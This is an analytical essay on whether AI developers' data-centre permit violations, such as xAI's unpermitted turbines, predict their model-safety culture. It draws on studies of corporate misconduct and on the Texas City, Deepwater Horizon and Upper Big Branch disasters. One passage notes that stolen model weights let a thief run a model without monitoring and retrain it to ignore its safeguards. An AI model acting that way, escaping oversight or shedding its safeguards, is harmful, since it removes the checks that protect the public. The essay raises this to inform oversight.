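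*Agency structure and firm culture* (Deily and Gray, 2007) comes closer to the question of whether AI developers' infrastructure compliance predicts their safety culture, because it compares two kinds of protective rule at the same sites. It studied US steel plants, which must follow both the EPA's pollution rules and the worker-safety rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Whether a plant complied with one agency's rules was "at most weakly related" to whether it complied with the other's. Yet plants that were likely to attract enforcement from one agency were also more likely to attract it from the other.

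This is the strongest evidence against inferring model safety from permit compliance. If a general attitude to rules decided whether a company complied, compliance with different kinds of rules should be most closely linked within a single plant, where the same managers are responsible for emissions and worker safety. A developer's power site and its model-testing team have much less in common. The steel industry may be unusual, since old equipment can make a plant fail one set of rules however careful its managers are. But the finding on enforcement is a reason for caution in any study that relies on official records, because those records could be correlated even when the underlying conduct is not.

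Gray and Deily (1996) had already found something similar for air pollution rules alone. The owning company's characteristics seemed to affect how regulators treated a steel plant more than whether the plant complied.

Other evidence seems to show a closer connection. Grossman, writing on the public-health blog The Pump Handle, reported that many plants with chronic Clean Air Act violations also had OSHA citations, including for exposing workers to asbestos, benzene and lead. These plants handle dangerous substances, so one leak can violate both air-pollution and worker-safety rules. We can't tell whether the violators had unusually many OSHA citations without knowing the citation rate at similar plants that obeyed the Clean Air Act.

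Complying with one set of rules can make it harder to comply with another. *Climate Policies and Workplace Safety* (2024), a draft paper, reports that companies short of money had more safety violations after new environmental rules forced them to change their operations. Large companies and publicly listed ones did not become less safe. A good environmental record might therefore hide cuts elsewhere, at least at a company that cannot afford to comply with both sets of rules.

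A general reputation for responsibility is not a good predictor either. Among large US steel, oil and paper companies, ratings of corporate citizenship, which cover matters such as charitable giving and the treatment of staff, had little relationship with how far the companies' plants kept their discharges below Clean Water Act limits. Because the ratings measured good works rather than past violations, this result does not contradict the accounting studies, but it is evidence against the broader idea that a company's good conduct in one area predicts its conduct in all others.

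### Who gets caught

The steel plants illustrate detection bias, which arises because recorded violations depend on who is inspected as well as who breaks rules. Suppose two factories break pollution and safety rules equally often, and every inspection finds one violation. The pollution and safety agencies each visit the first factory eight times a year, because it is large and close to a city, and the second factory twice. The first factory then has eight pollution violations and eight safety violations on record, and the second has two of each. Both factories had one violation per visit, but the totals would suggest that the first is four times as careless and that pollution violations predict safety violations.

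Different kinds of violations can also turn up at the same company because agencies follow each other's leads. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA & DOJ Follow Through on Worker Endangerment Initiative* quotes John Cruden, a Justice Department official, as saying that "those who mistreat their employees may also have environmental problems worth examining". EHS Daily Advisor's *OSHA Inspection Leads to Costly EPA Enforcement Settlement* describes an embalming-fluid manufacturer in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which OSHA cited for 41 violations in October 2009. The EPA inspected the same site three months later and found environmental violations, and the company agreed to pay $400,000.

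This practice may be a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it can make unrelated violations look strongly correlated. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 identical plants, each breaks one safety rule and one pollution rule. OSHA picks 100 at random and cites them all. The EPA also inspects 100, half of them plants that OSHA has cited. Half of the OSHA-cited plants then have a pollution violation on record, compared with about 6 per cent of the other 900. Plants with a safety citation appear nine times as likely to pollute illegally, although all 1,000 behave the same way.

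Negotiation also affects the record, because OSHA can reduce the number of violations, their seriousness or the fine after an inspection. *Do extralegal variables impact the post-inspection process* found some evidence that a state's political views and a plant's familiarity with the system affected these reductions, but its overall results cast doubt on the idea that factors outside the law sway OSHA's decisions.

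The accounting studies only partly address detection bias. Kedia and colleagues compared firms within industries and controlled for size, which removes some of the difference in scrutiny. They also used outcomes uncovered by different groups, including regulators and shareholders. SEC officials told them that the agency found suspects mainly through whistleblowers and did not use a database of other federal violations, which makes referrals less likely to explain the result. But they did not control for how often each firm was inspected.

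Data on auditors suggests how much detection can matter. In the same data, companies audited by one of the largest firms were 8.2 per cent more likely to have to restate their accounts. Large auditors presumably don't make companies less honest, so they probably catch more errors. The increase is nearly as large as the 9.2 per cent associated with a worse violation record.

Horne calculated some measures of accounting misreporting directly from companies' accounts, so they did not depend on whether anyone had caught the company. Several of these measures were also worse at companies engaged in misconduct, so detection probably does not explain the whole link. Detection is harder to rule out in Choi and colleagues' study, because the SEC investigated the original violations and also oversees accounts. They acknowledge that an SEC inquiry into one matter could have led a company to discover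 and correct accounting errors.

Mistakes in matching records to companies can also hide a real link. Kedia and colleagues list the food processor Archer-Daniels-Midland among firms with no violations in the whole period, although Horne describes its part in a mid-1990s price-fixing scandal. If such errors are random, the true relationship is somewhat stronger than the published one.

### Applying the results to AI developers

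Kedia and colleagues' method would miss most of the conduct at AI data centres. It relies on federal records, but state regulators imposed the penalties in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia, and a private organisation is suing xAI over Southaven. The toxic-release inventory mainly covers manufacturers, so a data centre's turbines would probably not count towards its owner's environmental score. xAI would most likely have no violations on record for Southaven. The method also assigns violations to parent companies, not customers, so DataOne's generators in Vineland would not appear on Microsoft's record.

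A researcher could build a better record from state files and permit applications, but would still have very few companies to compare. Kedia and colleagues had 57,920 firm-years, 476 of them with SEC actions. If an outcome were as rare as an SEC action, a study of ten developers over ten years could expect 0.44 cases if their records were average and 0.55 if their records were one standard deviation worse. That difference would be too small to detect. Failures of model safety may be far more common than SEC actions, which would help, but ten companies would still be too few to separate the effect of the record from differences in size, wealth and leadership.

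Developers' records are also short. The firms in the main analysis had been publicly traded for an average of 18 years, and the score covers five years so that isolated lapses count for less. xAI's first turbines in Memphis date from 2024. If a company has built two power sites in two years, its record may mostly reflect one decision and a few managers. Microsoft and Amazon have longer histories, but most of their records come from businesses largely unrelated to training AI models.

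Model safety has no close equivalent of a financial restatement. When a listed company corrects its accounts, it publishes the correction, and researchers can count it and identify the years affected. Companies prepare accounts under common rules, and outside auditors check them. Developers define many of their own safety tests, so the same omission could break one company's policy and be normal practice at another. A researcher would first have to decide what counts as a failure, then look for failures at developers that disclose very different amounts of information. The most open developer might appear to have the worst model safety because it published more of its mistakes.

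## Is the link due to lasting culture or to pressure?

The modest link between different kinds of violation could have two causes. Some companies may have a lasting trait, such as a habit of treating rules as obstacles, that affects everything they do. Or companies may break rules only when a deadline, a debt or a rival puts them under pressure.

Whether the link comes from culture or pressure affects what a compliance record can predict. If a developer ran turbines without a permit in 2025 because of a lasting culture, that is a reason to worry about a model it releases in 2029. If it did so because it needed power urgently, the record predicts misconduct only under similar pressure, and the developer may be no riskier than its rivals once it has a grid connection. xAI did in Southaven what it had done in Memphis, but this doesn't settle the question, because it wanted power quickly at both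 sites.

### A test based on timing

In a working paper summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's 2019 post *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?*, the accounting researcher Aneesh Raghunandan used timing to separate the two explanations. The data came from Violation Tracker, which lists more than 350,000 penalties, mostly from US federal regulators. Raghunandan compared these with financial misconduct, meaning SEC enforcement actions and large shareholder settlements.

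A lasting culture should link the two kinds of misconduct across years, because a company with a bad culture this year will probably still have one next year. Pressure should link them only within the same year. A company about to miss a profit target might inflate its accounts and also postpone maintenance to save money, but postponing next year's maintenance would not help it meet this year's target.

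Raghunandan found the pattern that pressure would produce, at least for misconduct that saves money quickly. Companies tended to commit violations such as wage theft (paying workers less than the law requires) in the same years as financial misconduct, but not before or after. Violations with a slower payoff, such as Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, appeared only after financial misconduct had begun, and environmental violations also tended to come later. Raghunandan concluded that non-financial misconduct "reflects actions rather than culture". If environmental violations do come later, a poor permit record would be a late sign of trouble elsewhere in a company, and less useful as a warning.

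The timing of violations may not distinguish culture from pressure. Pressure can last for years, as a shortage of electricity does, and would link violations across years just as culture would. A lax culture might lead to violations only when there is something to gain, which would link them within a year. The test also requires knowing when each violation happened. Most federal agencies publish only the date on which they detected or settled a violation, and Raghunandan (2021) acknowledged in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* that this makes it infeasible to establish the order of events.

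The 2021 paper, the published version of this research, therefore concentrated on wage theft, for which the Department of Labor records start and end dates. It covered 16,692 firm-years from 2004 to 2015 and found a different sequence. While a company was committing undetected wage theft, it was 1.8 percentage points less likely to commit financial misconduct, against an average likelihood of 4 per cent. After the department caught it, the likelihood rose by 2.1 points, to slightly above where it would have been without wage theft. Raghunandan's explanation is that a company that saves money by underpaying its staff has less need to falsify its accounts, until detection makes wage theft more expensive.

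This pattern doesn't look like that of a company that constantly breaks every kind of rule. But the drop before detection was only marginally significant, and the paper found no significant link between financial misconduct and detected environmental or workplace safety violations. The 2019 finding that environmental violations come last therefore deserves little weight.

### The case for a lasting trait

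Other researchers have found links across years. Miller (2024), in *Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements*, used Violation Tracker to show that federal penalties are linked to later restatements. Miller considers three explanations: culture, shared incentives, and shared controls, such as a single internal audit department that checks both accounts and safety procedures.

Miller also cites a study by Altamuro and colleagues, which found that US pharmaceutical companies that failed drug-safety inspections were more likely to restate their accounts. Factory staff were responsible for the inspection failures and head-office accountants for the accounts, so the two groups probably overlapped very little. The study is therefore a closer parallel than most of the evidence to an AI developer, where different people run the turbine yard and test the models.

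However, Miller's dates are a problem for the cultural explanation. A restatement issued in 2015 may correct figures from 2012. If the company also broke a pollution rule in 2012, the data would show a link across years even though a single bad year had caused both. Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal avoided this problem by using the year in which the accounts were wrong, but five years of financial strain could produce the same results as five years of bad culture.

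The two designs have opposite weaknesses. Raghunandan's 2021 paper compares each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything constant about the company, including a permanently lax culture. It can therefore show that pressure matters, but it can't rule out that culture matters too. Miller compares companies with one another, so lasting differences between them still affect the results. Those differences include complexity and outside scrutiny as well as culture, and Miller doesn't control for company size.

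### Profit targets, cash and injuries

Researchers have found firmer evidence by measuring a pressure on companies and looking at what they do under it. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied companies that exactly met or slightly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts. These companies are more likely than others to have strained to reach the target. According to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), the data covered 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, with 35,350 yearly injury records from individual workplaces.

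OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured in a year at companies that only just met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other factors, the injury rate was 5 to 15 per cent higher at the companies that only just met their forecasts. The increase was associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts to easily postponed spending, which may include training and supervision. Companies that missed their forecasts had lower injury rates, which suggests that bad management is not the whole explanation.

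The effect was weaker where injuries cost the company more. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel report this for heavily unionised industries, states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Outside scrutiny may also reduce injuries. Although analysts set the forecasts that create the pressure, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage.

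Wage theft responds to the same pressure. Raghunandan found it in 9.4 per cent of firm-years, and companies that only just met their forecasts were 1.3 percentage points more likely to commit it. Wage theft also rose by 4 points among companies based in regions where appeal courts made it harder to hold executives personally liable, and fell by about 2 points where courts made it easier. A company's culture is unlikely to change because of a court ruling, so these shifts are good evidence that incentives matter.

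A shortage of money has similar effects. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with companies' finances. When a company's debt relative to its assets was one standard deviation higher, its injury rate the following year was 5.6 per cent higher. Injury rates had no link with future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

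Companies with a lot of debt may differ from others in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let US companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits.
- In 2008, companies with large debts falling due could not easily borrow again because of the financial crisis. Their injuries rose.
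- Between 2002 and 2009, oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel to over $130 and then fell sharply. When prices were high, injuries fell at workplaces that oil companies owned but that did not produce oil.

A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by an estimated 8 to 12 per cent. The 2008 comparison is the weakest of the three, because injury rates at the two groups of companies were already following different trends before the crisis.

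The oil result matters most for AI developers because it shows pressure spreading from one part of a company to another. The price of oil had no obvious bearing on how dangerous the other workplaces were, but they shared a budget with the oil business, so the pressure could spread even if staff did not share an attitude to rules. The test covered only 19 oil companies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

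Compliance records can miss this kind of harm. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer workplace safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest this could be because a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a specific rule.

### Rivals can corrupt a company or discipline it

AI developers face pressure from rivals as well as investors, and the research on competition is mixed. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a station that fails them may lose their repair business to a more lenient one.

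Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, that is roughly one pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police forces and universities, had no customers to lose, and their results did not vary with the number of nearby rivals. The effect was confined almost entirely to cars made before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. These two comparisons make it hard to attribute the result to differences between crowded and quiet neighbourhoods.

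Stations in their first year responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did. New stations had few loyal customers and, because prices were fixed, could not attract more by charging less. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a similar pattern among carmakers, with fiercer competition leading to more cheating on emissions.

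Chen, Su and colleagues, in *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, found the opposite across US industry. They studied 64,173 firm-years between 2000 and 2018, and measured competition by how closely a company's description of its products matched changes in its rivals' descriptions. Violations occurred in 7.4 per cent of firm-years in the most competitive third of the sample, compared with 17 per cent in the least competitive third. Part of this gap arises because companies in less competitive markets tend to be larger. After controls for size, industry and other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in competition was still associated with roughly 30 per cent lower penalties.

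Chen and colleagues argue that misconduct hurts a company more when it faces more competition, because customers, employees and investors can leave more easily. Sales growth was lower at companies with violations, particularly in competitive markets. They also studied 36 large cuts in import tariffs, which exposed American manufacturers to more foreign competition, and found that misconduct fell afterwards in the affected industries. They are cautious about calling this a causal effect.

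The two findings are compatible if the effect of competition depends on what customers want. Drivers benefit from a lenient emissions test, and the people who breathe the exhaust are not the testing station's customers. In many of the cases Chen and colleagues studied, the misconduct harmed or offended people who could take their business or labour elsewhere.

Unpermitted turbines are more like the emissions tests. Customers who rent computing benefit from getting it early, and residents of Southaven cannot punish xAI by switching supplier. A few customers do object, as some did to Anthropic's Memphis lease. For model safety, competition should encourage developers to test for faults that would drive customers away, such as leaks of their data. But if a model helps someone make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and some customers may prefer a model that refuses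 fewer requests.

Thanassoulis (2022) adds a reason why competitive pressure might weaken model safety less than it weakens permit compliance. In this theoretical model, markets with many small competitors are not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Researchers who fear that an AI model could kill people may well have such a response, whereas a missing air permit is less likely to provoke one. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so the result may not apply to them.

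### Which companies give way

Pressure and culture can also work together. Raghunandan tested this by comparing companies that had recent violations of other kinds, such as environmental or safety violations, with companies that had none. A tight profit target raised the rate of wage theft by 3.3 percentage points, about a third of the average rate, among companies with such violations, but by only 0.1 points among those without.

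The record therefore predicted more wage theft only under pressure. By the paper's coefficients, when companies had a tight target to meet, those with recent violations were 1.5 points more likely to commit wage theft than those without. When there was no such target, they were 1.7 points less likely. Averaging over all years could easily have made the record look uninformative.

This is a single result about large listed companies and underpaid workers, and a second measure of culture, based on weaknesses in companies' financial controls, showed no such effect. But it suggests that a compliance record may be more useful for identifying which companies will break a rule when following it becomes expensive than for judging a company's character in general.

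### One race or two?

AI developers compete for processors and the electricity to run them, and also to release the best models. If both kinds of competition create the same pressure, a developer that cuts corners on permits is probably also under that pressure when it decides whether to release a model. But if the pressures are separate, its permit record may reflect pressure that its model-safety team never feels.

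The pressure to get more computing power and the pressure to release models are separate in several ways. A developer can relieve a shortage of computing power by renting someone else's, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1. The pressure to release a model depends on how good rivals' models are and can change within a day. The two pressures also affect different staff, and a developer can be under one without the other.

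But teams inside a developer share a limited supply of computing, much as the parts of the oil companies shared cash. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes processor time that could otherwise train the next model or serve paying customers. When computing is scarce, managers have a reason to shorten the tests, even if they respect every rule. A power shortage can therefore weaken model safety even if no careless attitude spreads from the site team.

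The table sets out what each explanation predicts for developers in different positions.

| Developer's position | If its permit record reflects a lasting trait | If its permit record reflects pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Short of power, ahead in models, poor record | Careless with models already | Careful with releases while its lead lasts, though tests may be short of computing |
| Short of power, behind in models, poor record | Careless with models already | Likely to rush releases, because it is under both pressures |
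| Enough power, behind in models, clean record | Careful with models | Likely to rush releases, and its clean record gives no warning |
| Enough power, ahead in models, clean record | Careful with models | Careful for now, but untested |

The culture and pressure explanations differ most for a developer that is short of electricity but has better models than its rivals. It can delay a release by a month for further tests, because its customers have no better model to switch to. If pressure caused its permit violations, they are a poor guide to how it will handle its next release. They become more relevant if a rival catches up, since the developer has already shown how it acts when waiting would set it back. The electricity shortage could itself let a rival catch up, because a developer without enough computing will struggle to stay ahead. An outsider should therefore give the same permit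 record more weight as the developer's lead shrinks.

The clean records deserve as much caution as the poor ones. A developer that has never had to wait for electricity has had no reason to run turbines without a permit, so its clean record shows only that it was not tempted. The record would be much better evidence of safety culture if the developer had been short of power and waited for its permits anyway.

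Anthropic's lease fits the pressure explanation fairly well, since the company needed computing capacity quickly. If pressure was the cause, Anthropic is likely to become more selective about suppliers once it has spare capacity.

xAI's conduct is harder to explain by a shortage. Its parent company rented out the whole of Colossus 1 while xAI was still adding turbines in Southaven. A company desperate for computing for its own models would not normally rent out so much of it. Other pressures may have been at work, however. Colossus 2 may have needed power that Memphis could not supply, and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, which gives managers a reason to show rapid growth, much as a profit forecast does.

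The permanent plant in Southaven will provide a better test. If xAI removes the temporary turbines once the plant can replace them, a shortage of power would reasonably explain their use. If it keeps them running, or installs more at another site where it could have waited for a permit, a lasting trait becomes a more likely explanation.

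## Do routine violations foretell major accidents?

Permit violations are common and each does limited harm, whereas the AI accidents people fear most would be rare and severe. A company's everyday breaches may therefore be a poor predictor of its risk of disaster, whether they come from a lasting culture or from pressure. Oil refining and coal mining offer better evidence than AI because both industries have long records of minor violations and disasters.

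### Two kinds of safety

Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents in hazardous systems. In a refinery, it means preventing explosions, fires and toxic leaks by inspecting pipes, testing alarms and working out what would happen if a valve stuck. Personal safety means protecting workers from everyday falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. A refinery can be good at one and bad at the other, because habits that prevent falls, such as holding the handrail, do not stop pipes from corroding.

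According to an older theory, small and large accidents are closely connected. In 1931 the insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. This makes sense if both have the same cause, since a loose stair that usually bruises people may eventually kill someone, but much less sense if the small accidents are falls and the large one is an explosion.

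Some minor failures do make major accidents much more likely, because hazardous plants rely on several safeguards at once. Suppose a tank has three independent safeguards, each out of order 1 per cent of the time. All three will be out of order together one-millionth of the time. If poor maintenance raises each figure to 10 per cent, that becomes one-thousandth. A tenfold increase in broken safeguards has made a disaster a thousand times more likely, while the number of minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, may not have changed.

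The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. A plant with a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. A plant with five times the risk still has a 60 per cent chance.

### Good injury rates before two disasters

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that processes petrol ingredients. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the control system showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people in or near office trailers beside the unit and injuring 180.

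Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told BP's head of refining that their injury rate was the "best ever". Meanwhile, leaks and spills had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this number but did not use it to manage the refinery. The site also completed fewer of the actions required to deal with known process safety problems on time, down from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. Its process safety manager said this decline had followed a decision to stop counting the actions towards bonuses.

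BP appointed an outside panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The rates reflected a real improvement in personal safety, but personal safety involves different hazards from process safety.

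Unlike the Dutch helicopter squadron's survey, the survey of the refinery's safety culture revealed a weakness before the accident. Consultants questioned 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people in late 2004. In January 2005 they reported that staff had an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents. Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. The refinery's leader accepted the findings and presented them to supervisors six days before the explosion, adding that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

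An outsider would have learned much less from the refinery's compliance record. OSHA had inspected the site several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising the risk of a catastrophe. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations and imposed a $21 million fine, then the largest in its history. OSHA had concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, so the low injury rate that misled BP also helped to keep inspectors away. The record did contain one better warning than the injury rate. In 1992, OSHA had cited a similar vent system at the refinery as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement.

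The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had an even better injury record, having gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on this record. That day, a well that the rig was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosions killed 11 people. Preventing a blowout depends on sound cement, correctly interpreted pressure tests and a working valve assembly on the seabed, and an injury rate measures none of these.

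These two cases show that an organization can have a good record on one hazard while seriously neglecting another, and the same should apply to AI developers with clean permit records. The cases can't show how often a low injury rate precedes a disaster, since people study them only because the disasters happened.

### Upper Big Branch

Fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine, operated by a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had a poor compliance record, and many of its violations concerned the hazards that caused the explosion.

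The federal mine regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), found that poor ventilation and a roof fall at Upper Big Branch let methane build up near a coal-cutting machine. The machine had worn cutting bits and seven missing water sprays, so it probably made hot streaks on the rock that ignited the gas. The small methane explosion set off coal dust that had built up through the mine. Miners normally spread crushed limestone, called rock dust, to stop coal dust from exploding, but the mine had far too little of it. The coal dust explosion killed people as far as 5,000 feet from the point of ignition.

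Inspectors had been finding these problems for months. In 2009 they issued 515 citations and orders to the mine, according to the West Virginia Governor's Independent Investigative Panel. These included 48 orders to withdraw miners from part of the mine because of repeated serious violations. They also cited the mine nearly two dozen times for failing to follow its own ventilation plan. *Mine Received 61 Closure Orders Prior To Disaster*, a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes repeated citations for explosive coal dust in the months before the accident.

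The mine's internal records were worse. Between 10 March and 4 April 2010, its examiners noted 561 times that a conveyor belt area needed rock dust, but only 65 times that somebody had applied it. A two-man crew did the work part-time, with a machine more than 25 years old that kept clogging. One of them wrote in the crew's notebook, "I'm set up to fail here." A crew member testified that managers sent the crew to places where inspectors had already cited the mine for too little rock dust. The managers treated each citation as a problem with one spot, although it was also a sign that the whole mine needed more dust.

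The number of citations was a weaker warning than their type. Upper Big Branch had about 1.8 times as many citations in 2009 as mines of similar size and output, which averaged 292, but it received nine times as many of the most serious orders per hour of inspection. Sunlight Foundation's *Upper Big Branch Mine Had Most Serious Citations* (2010) compared it with another Massey mine, Ruby Energy, which had more citations (573) and nearly twice as much in fines. Ranking the two mines by citations or fines would have suggested that a disaster was more likely at Ruby Energy, but Ruby Energy received only 15 of the most serious orders, compared with 48 at Upper Big Branch.

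No one could have used even the serious orders to predict when an explosion would happen. Upper Big Branch had also received them at almost nine times the national rate in 2006, but the rate fell below average the following year. An observer who predicted a disaster from the 2006 rate would have looked wrong for nearly four years. The mine may have been lucky, or its managers may have fixed enough problems to lower the risk for a while.

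After the fatal explosion, MSHA issued the mine's operator 369 citations and orders, 12 of them for violations that had contributed to the explosion. The other 357, about 97 per cent, were for violations that had not directly contributed to it.

This suggests testing any compliance record by asking whether obeying the rule would have made the accident less likely. The ventilation and coal dust citations at Upper Big Branch pass this test because they described conditions that later killed people. At Texas City, the 1992 citation was causally connected to the overfilled tower, but the falling number of minor injuries was not.

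### Studies of many mines and plants

Researchers have tested the connection statistically, though mostly for injuries rather than disasters. *Poor adherence to dust, noise and safety regulations predict injury rates* (Friedman, Shannon and colleagues, 2023) combined federal data on violations, injuries, dust and noise for each US underground coal mine from 2000 to 2019. For every ten additional violations in a year that the regulator classed as "significant and substantial", meaning likely to cause serious harm, the injury rate was 2 per cent higher.

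That effect is small. Upper Big Branch had 202 such violations in 2009, roughly 100 more than the average for similar mines. By this estimate, its injury rate would be about 23 per cent higher than theirs, which gives little idea of the danger its miners faced. Its true injury rate was also hard to know, because the mine reported only half the accidents that MSHA found it had in 2009.

In a 13-year sample of US mines, 87 per cent of the 772 deaths were in accidents that killed one person, so a study of deaths would not show whether citations predict major accidents. Explosions are too rare for researchers to estimate how well citations predict them.

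Citations can also make later accidents less likely by forcing a mine to fix the cited problem. In *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety*, Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014) grouped citations from 2003 to 2010 by the part of safety management they concerned, to find out which kinds did most to reduce injuries. If enforcement works, a mine with many citations may become safer than its record suggests, and a study that compares citations with later injuries will underestimate how dangerous the cited conditions were. Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern after deaths. A mine's injury rate was 11.9 per cent higher in a year when a miner died there, but fell by 10.4 per cent in the following year.

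A study of 63 nuclear sites by Morrow and colleagues tested culture surveys against measures closer to process safety. Plants with better survey scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.37 in the year of the survey and −0.27 in the next. Of the study's 11 measures, only the rate of accidents to workers had no significant correlation with plants' overall scores in either year. A survey that gives some indication of how well people run a reactor can therefore be a poor guide to how often they get hurt.

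Some of the study's results were less stable. Plants whose staff rated their training highly had fewer unplanned shutdowns that year, but the correlation shrank from −0.46 to −0.09 by the next year. Morrow and colleagues warn that a single survey can't establish cause and effect, and that there is no agreed score for a healthy safety culture. They also had no major accident to predict, so they relied on smaller events that might indicate declining performance. An earlier study, *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, found that a scale designed to measure safety culture did not distinguish between groups of staff at one plant who should have differed.

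Together, these studies support using violations and surveys to identify sites that need a closer look, but not to forecast a particular disaster. The evidence for forecasting is even weaker when the violations and the disaster involve different hazards.

### Which data-centre violations could lead to a model accident?

An air permit violation fails the causal-path test for AI because it doesn't make a model less safe. If xAI had held a major-source permit for every turbine in Southaven, its neighbours would probably have breathed cleaner air, but its Grok model would have been just as likely to help someone build a weapon. The violation might even have made the model slightly safer, because the extra electricity gave xAI more computing power, some of which it could have used for safety tests.

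Weak security at a data centre is different because it can lead to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. A developer makes such theft easier if it lets unvetted contractors into its server halls or leaves the software that controls its machines unprotected. If an inspector or auditor recorded these failures, the records would be comparable to the coal dust citations at Upper Big Branch, which documented a hazard that contributed to the explosion there.

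SpaceX's permit history in Memphis is weak evidence about the safety of Anthropic's models, but its control over who enters Colossus 1 could affect them directly. A tenant can reduce its dependence on the landlord, but not remove it, by encrypting its files and managing its own software. Outsiders who want to judge the lease by its effect on model safety should ask about guards and access logs before they ask about turbines.

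Misleading a regulator can also help cause an accident. Upper Big Branch's operator kept two sets of books and left some hazards out of the set inspectors could read. Its staff warned miners underground when inspectors arrived, giving them time to hide or fix problems. MSHA counted these warnings among the 12 violations that contributed to the explosion, because they prevented inspectors from finding the others. An AI developer that gave false test results to an authority overseeing its models would be doing something similar.

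A false report to an air regulator would not have this direct effect, because an air regulator can't stop the release of a dangerous model. It would still be more worrying than a missing permit, because it would show that the company is willing to deceive. On this point, the evidence from Southaven favours xAI, whose reports to the state in 2025 appear to have been accurate.

| Conduct at a data centre | Direct effect on model safety | Possible indirect evidence |
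|---|---|---|
| Running turbines without an air permit | None | Managers may put speed ahead of other safeguards |
| Exceeding a fuel limit during a power cut | None | Little, unless the company fails to correct the cause |
| Letting unvetted people reach the servers | Makes theft or tampering easier | Managers may neglect security elsewhere |
| Giving an air regulator false figures | None | Managers may also deceive authorities that oversee models |
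| Hiding model test results from an authority | Prevents the authority from acting | Other published results become less credible |
| Punishing staff who report hazards | None if confined to the site | Model testers may also be afraid to speak |

### A shared manager

Defenders of the permit argument can reply that a violation can help predict an accident without causing it. A manager who ignores an environmental engineer may also ignore a model tester, so the permit violation and the model failure could have a common cause. MSHA took this view of Upper Big Branch. It traced the explosion to particular violations but called the company's unlawful policies and practices the root cause.

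The mine's senior manager put production first in several areas, so neglect in one was a fair warning about the others. Chris Blanchard, president of the Massey subsidiary, used to drive 40 miles to the regulator's office to ask for quick approval of ventilation changes. When a worker told him in 2008 that the rock-dusting machine needed repairs, he replied that he hadn't known the mine had one. When a foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, a witness heard Blanchard threaten to get rid of the whole crew.

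Some statistical evidence supports this too. Friedman and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in coal dust samples over the legal limit was associated with a 2.9 per cent higher rate of sudden injuries, even though breathing coal dust usually damages the lungs over years rather than causing sudden injuries. Poor management of the whole mine could explain both, although dusty mines may also be more dangerous for physical reasons, such as poor visibility. The association is small even though the same managers were responsible for both dust and injuries at each mine.

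BP's refineries provide evidence on whether such habits extend beyond one site. The Baker Panel found that each of the five refineries it examined had its own process safety culture. Staff at Cherry Point, in Washington state, worked in an open and trusting environment, while those at Texas City did not. If culture varied this much between refineries with the same owner and kind of work, it could vary at least as much between a developer's power plant and its model-testing team. But the panel also found that all five tolerated serious departures from safe practice. BP's top executives set budgets and goals for all of them, and the Chemical Safety Board linked years of budget cuts to poor maintenance, training and staffing at Texas City.

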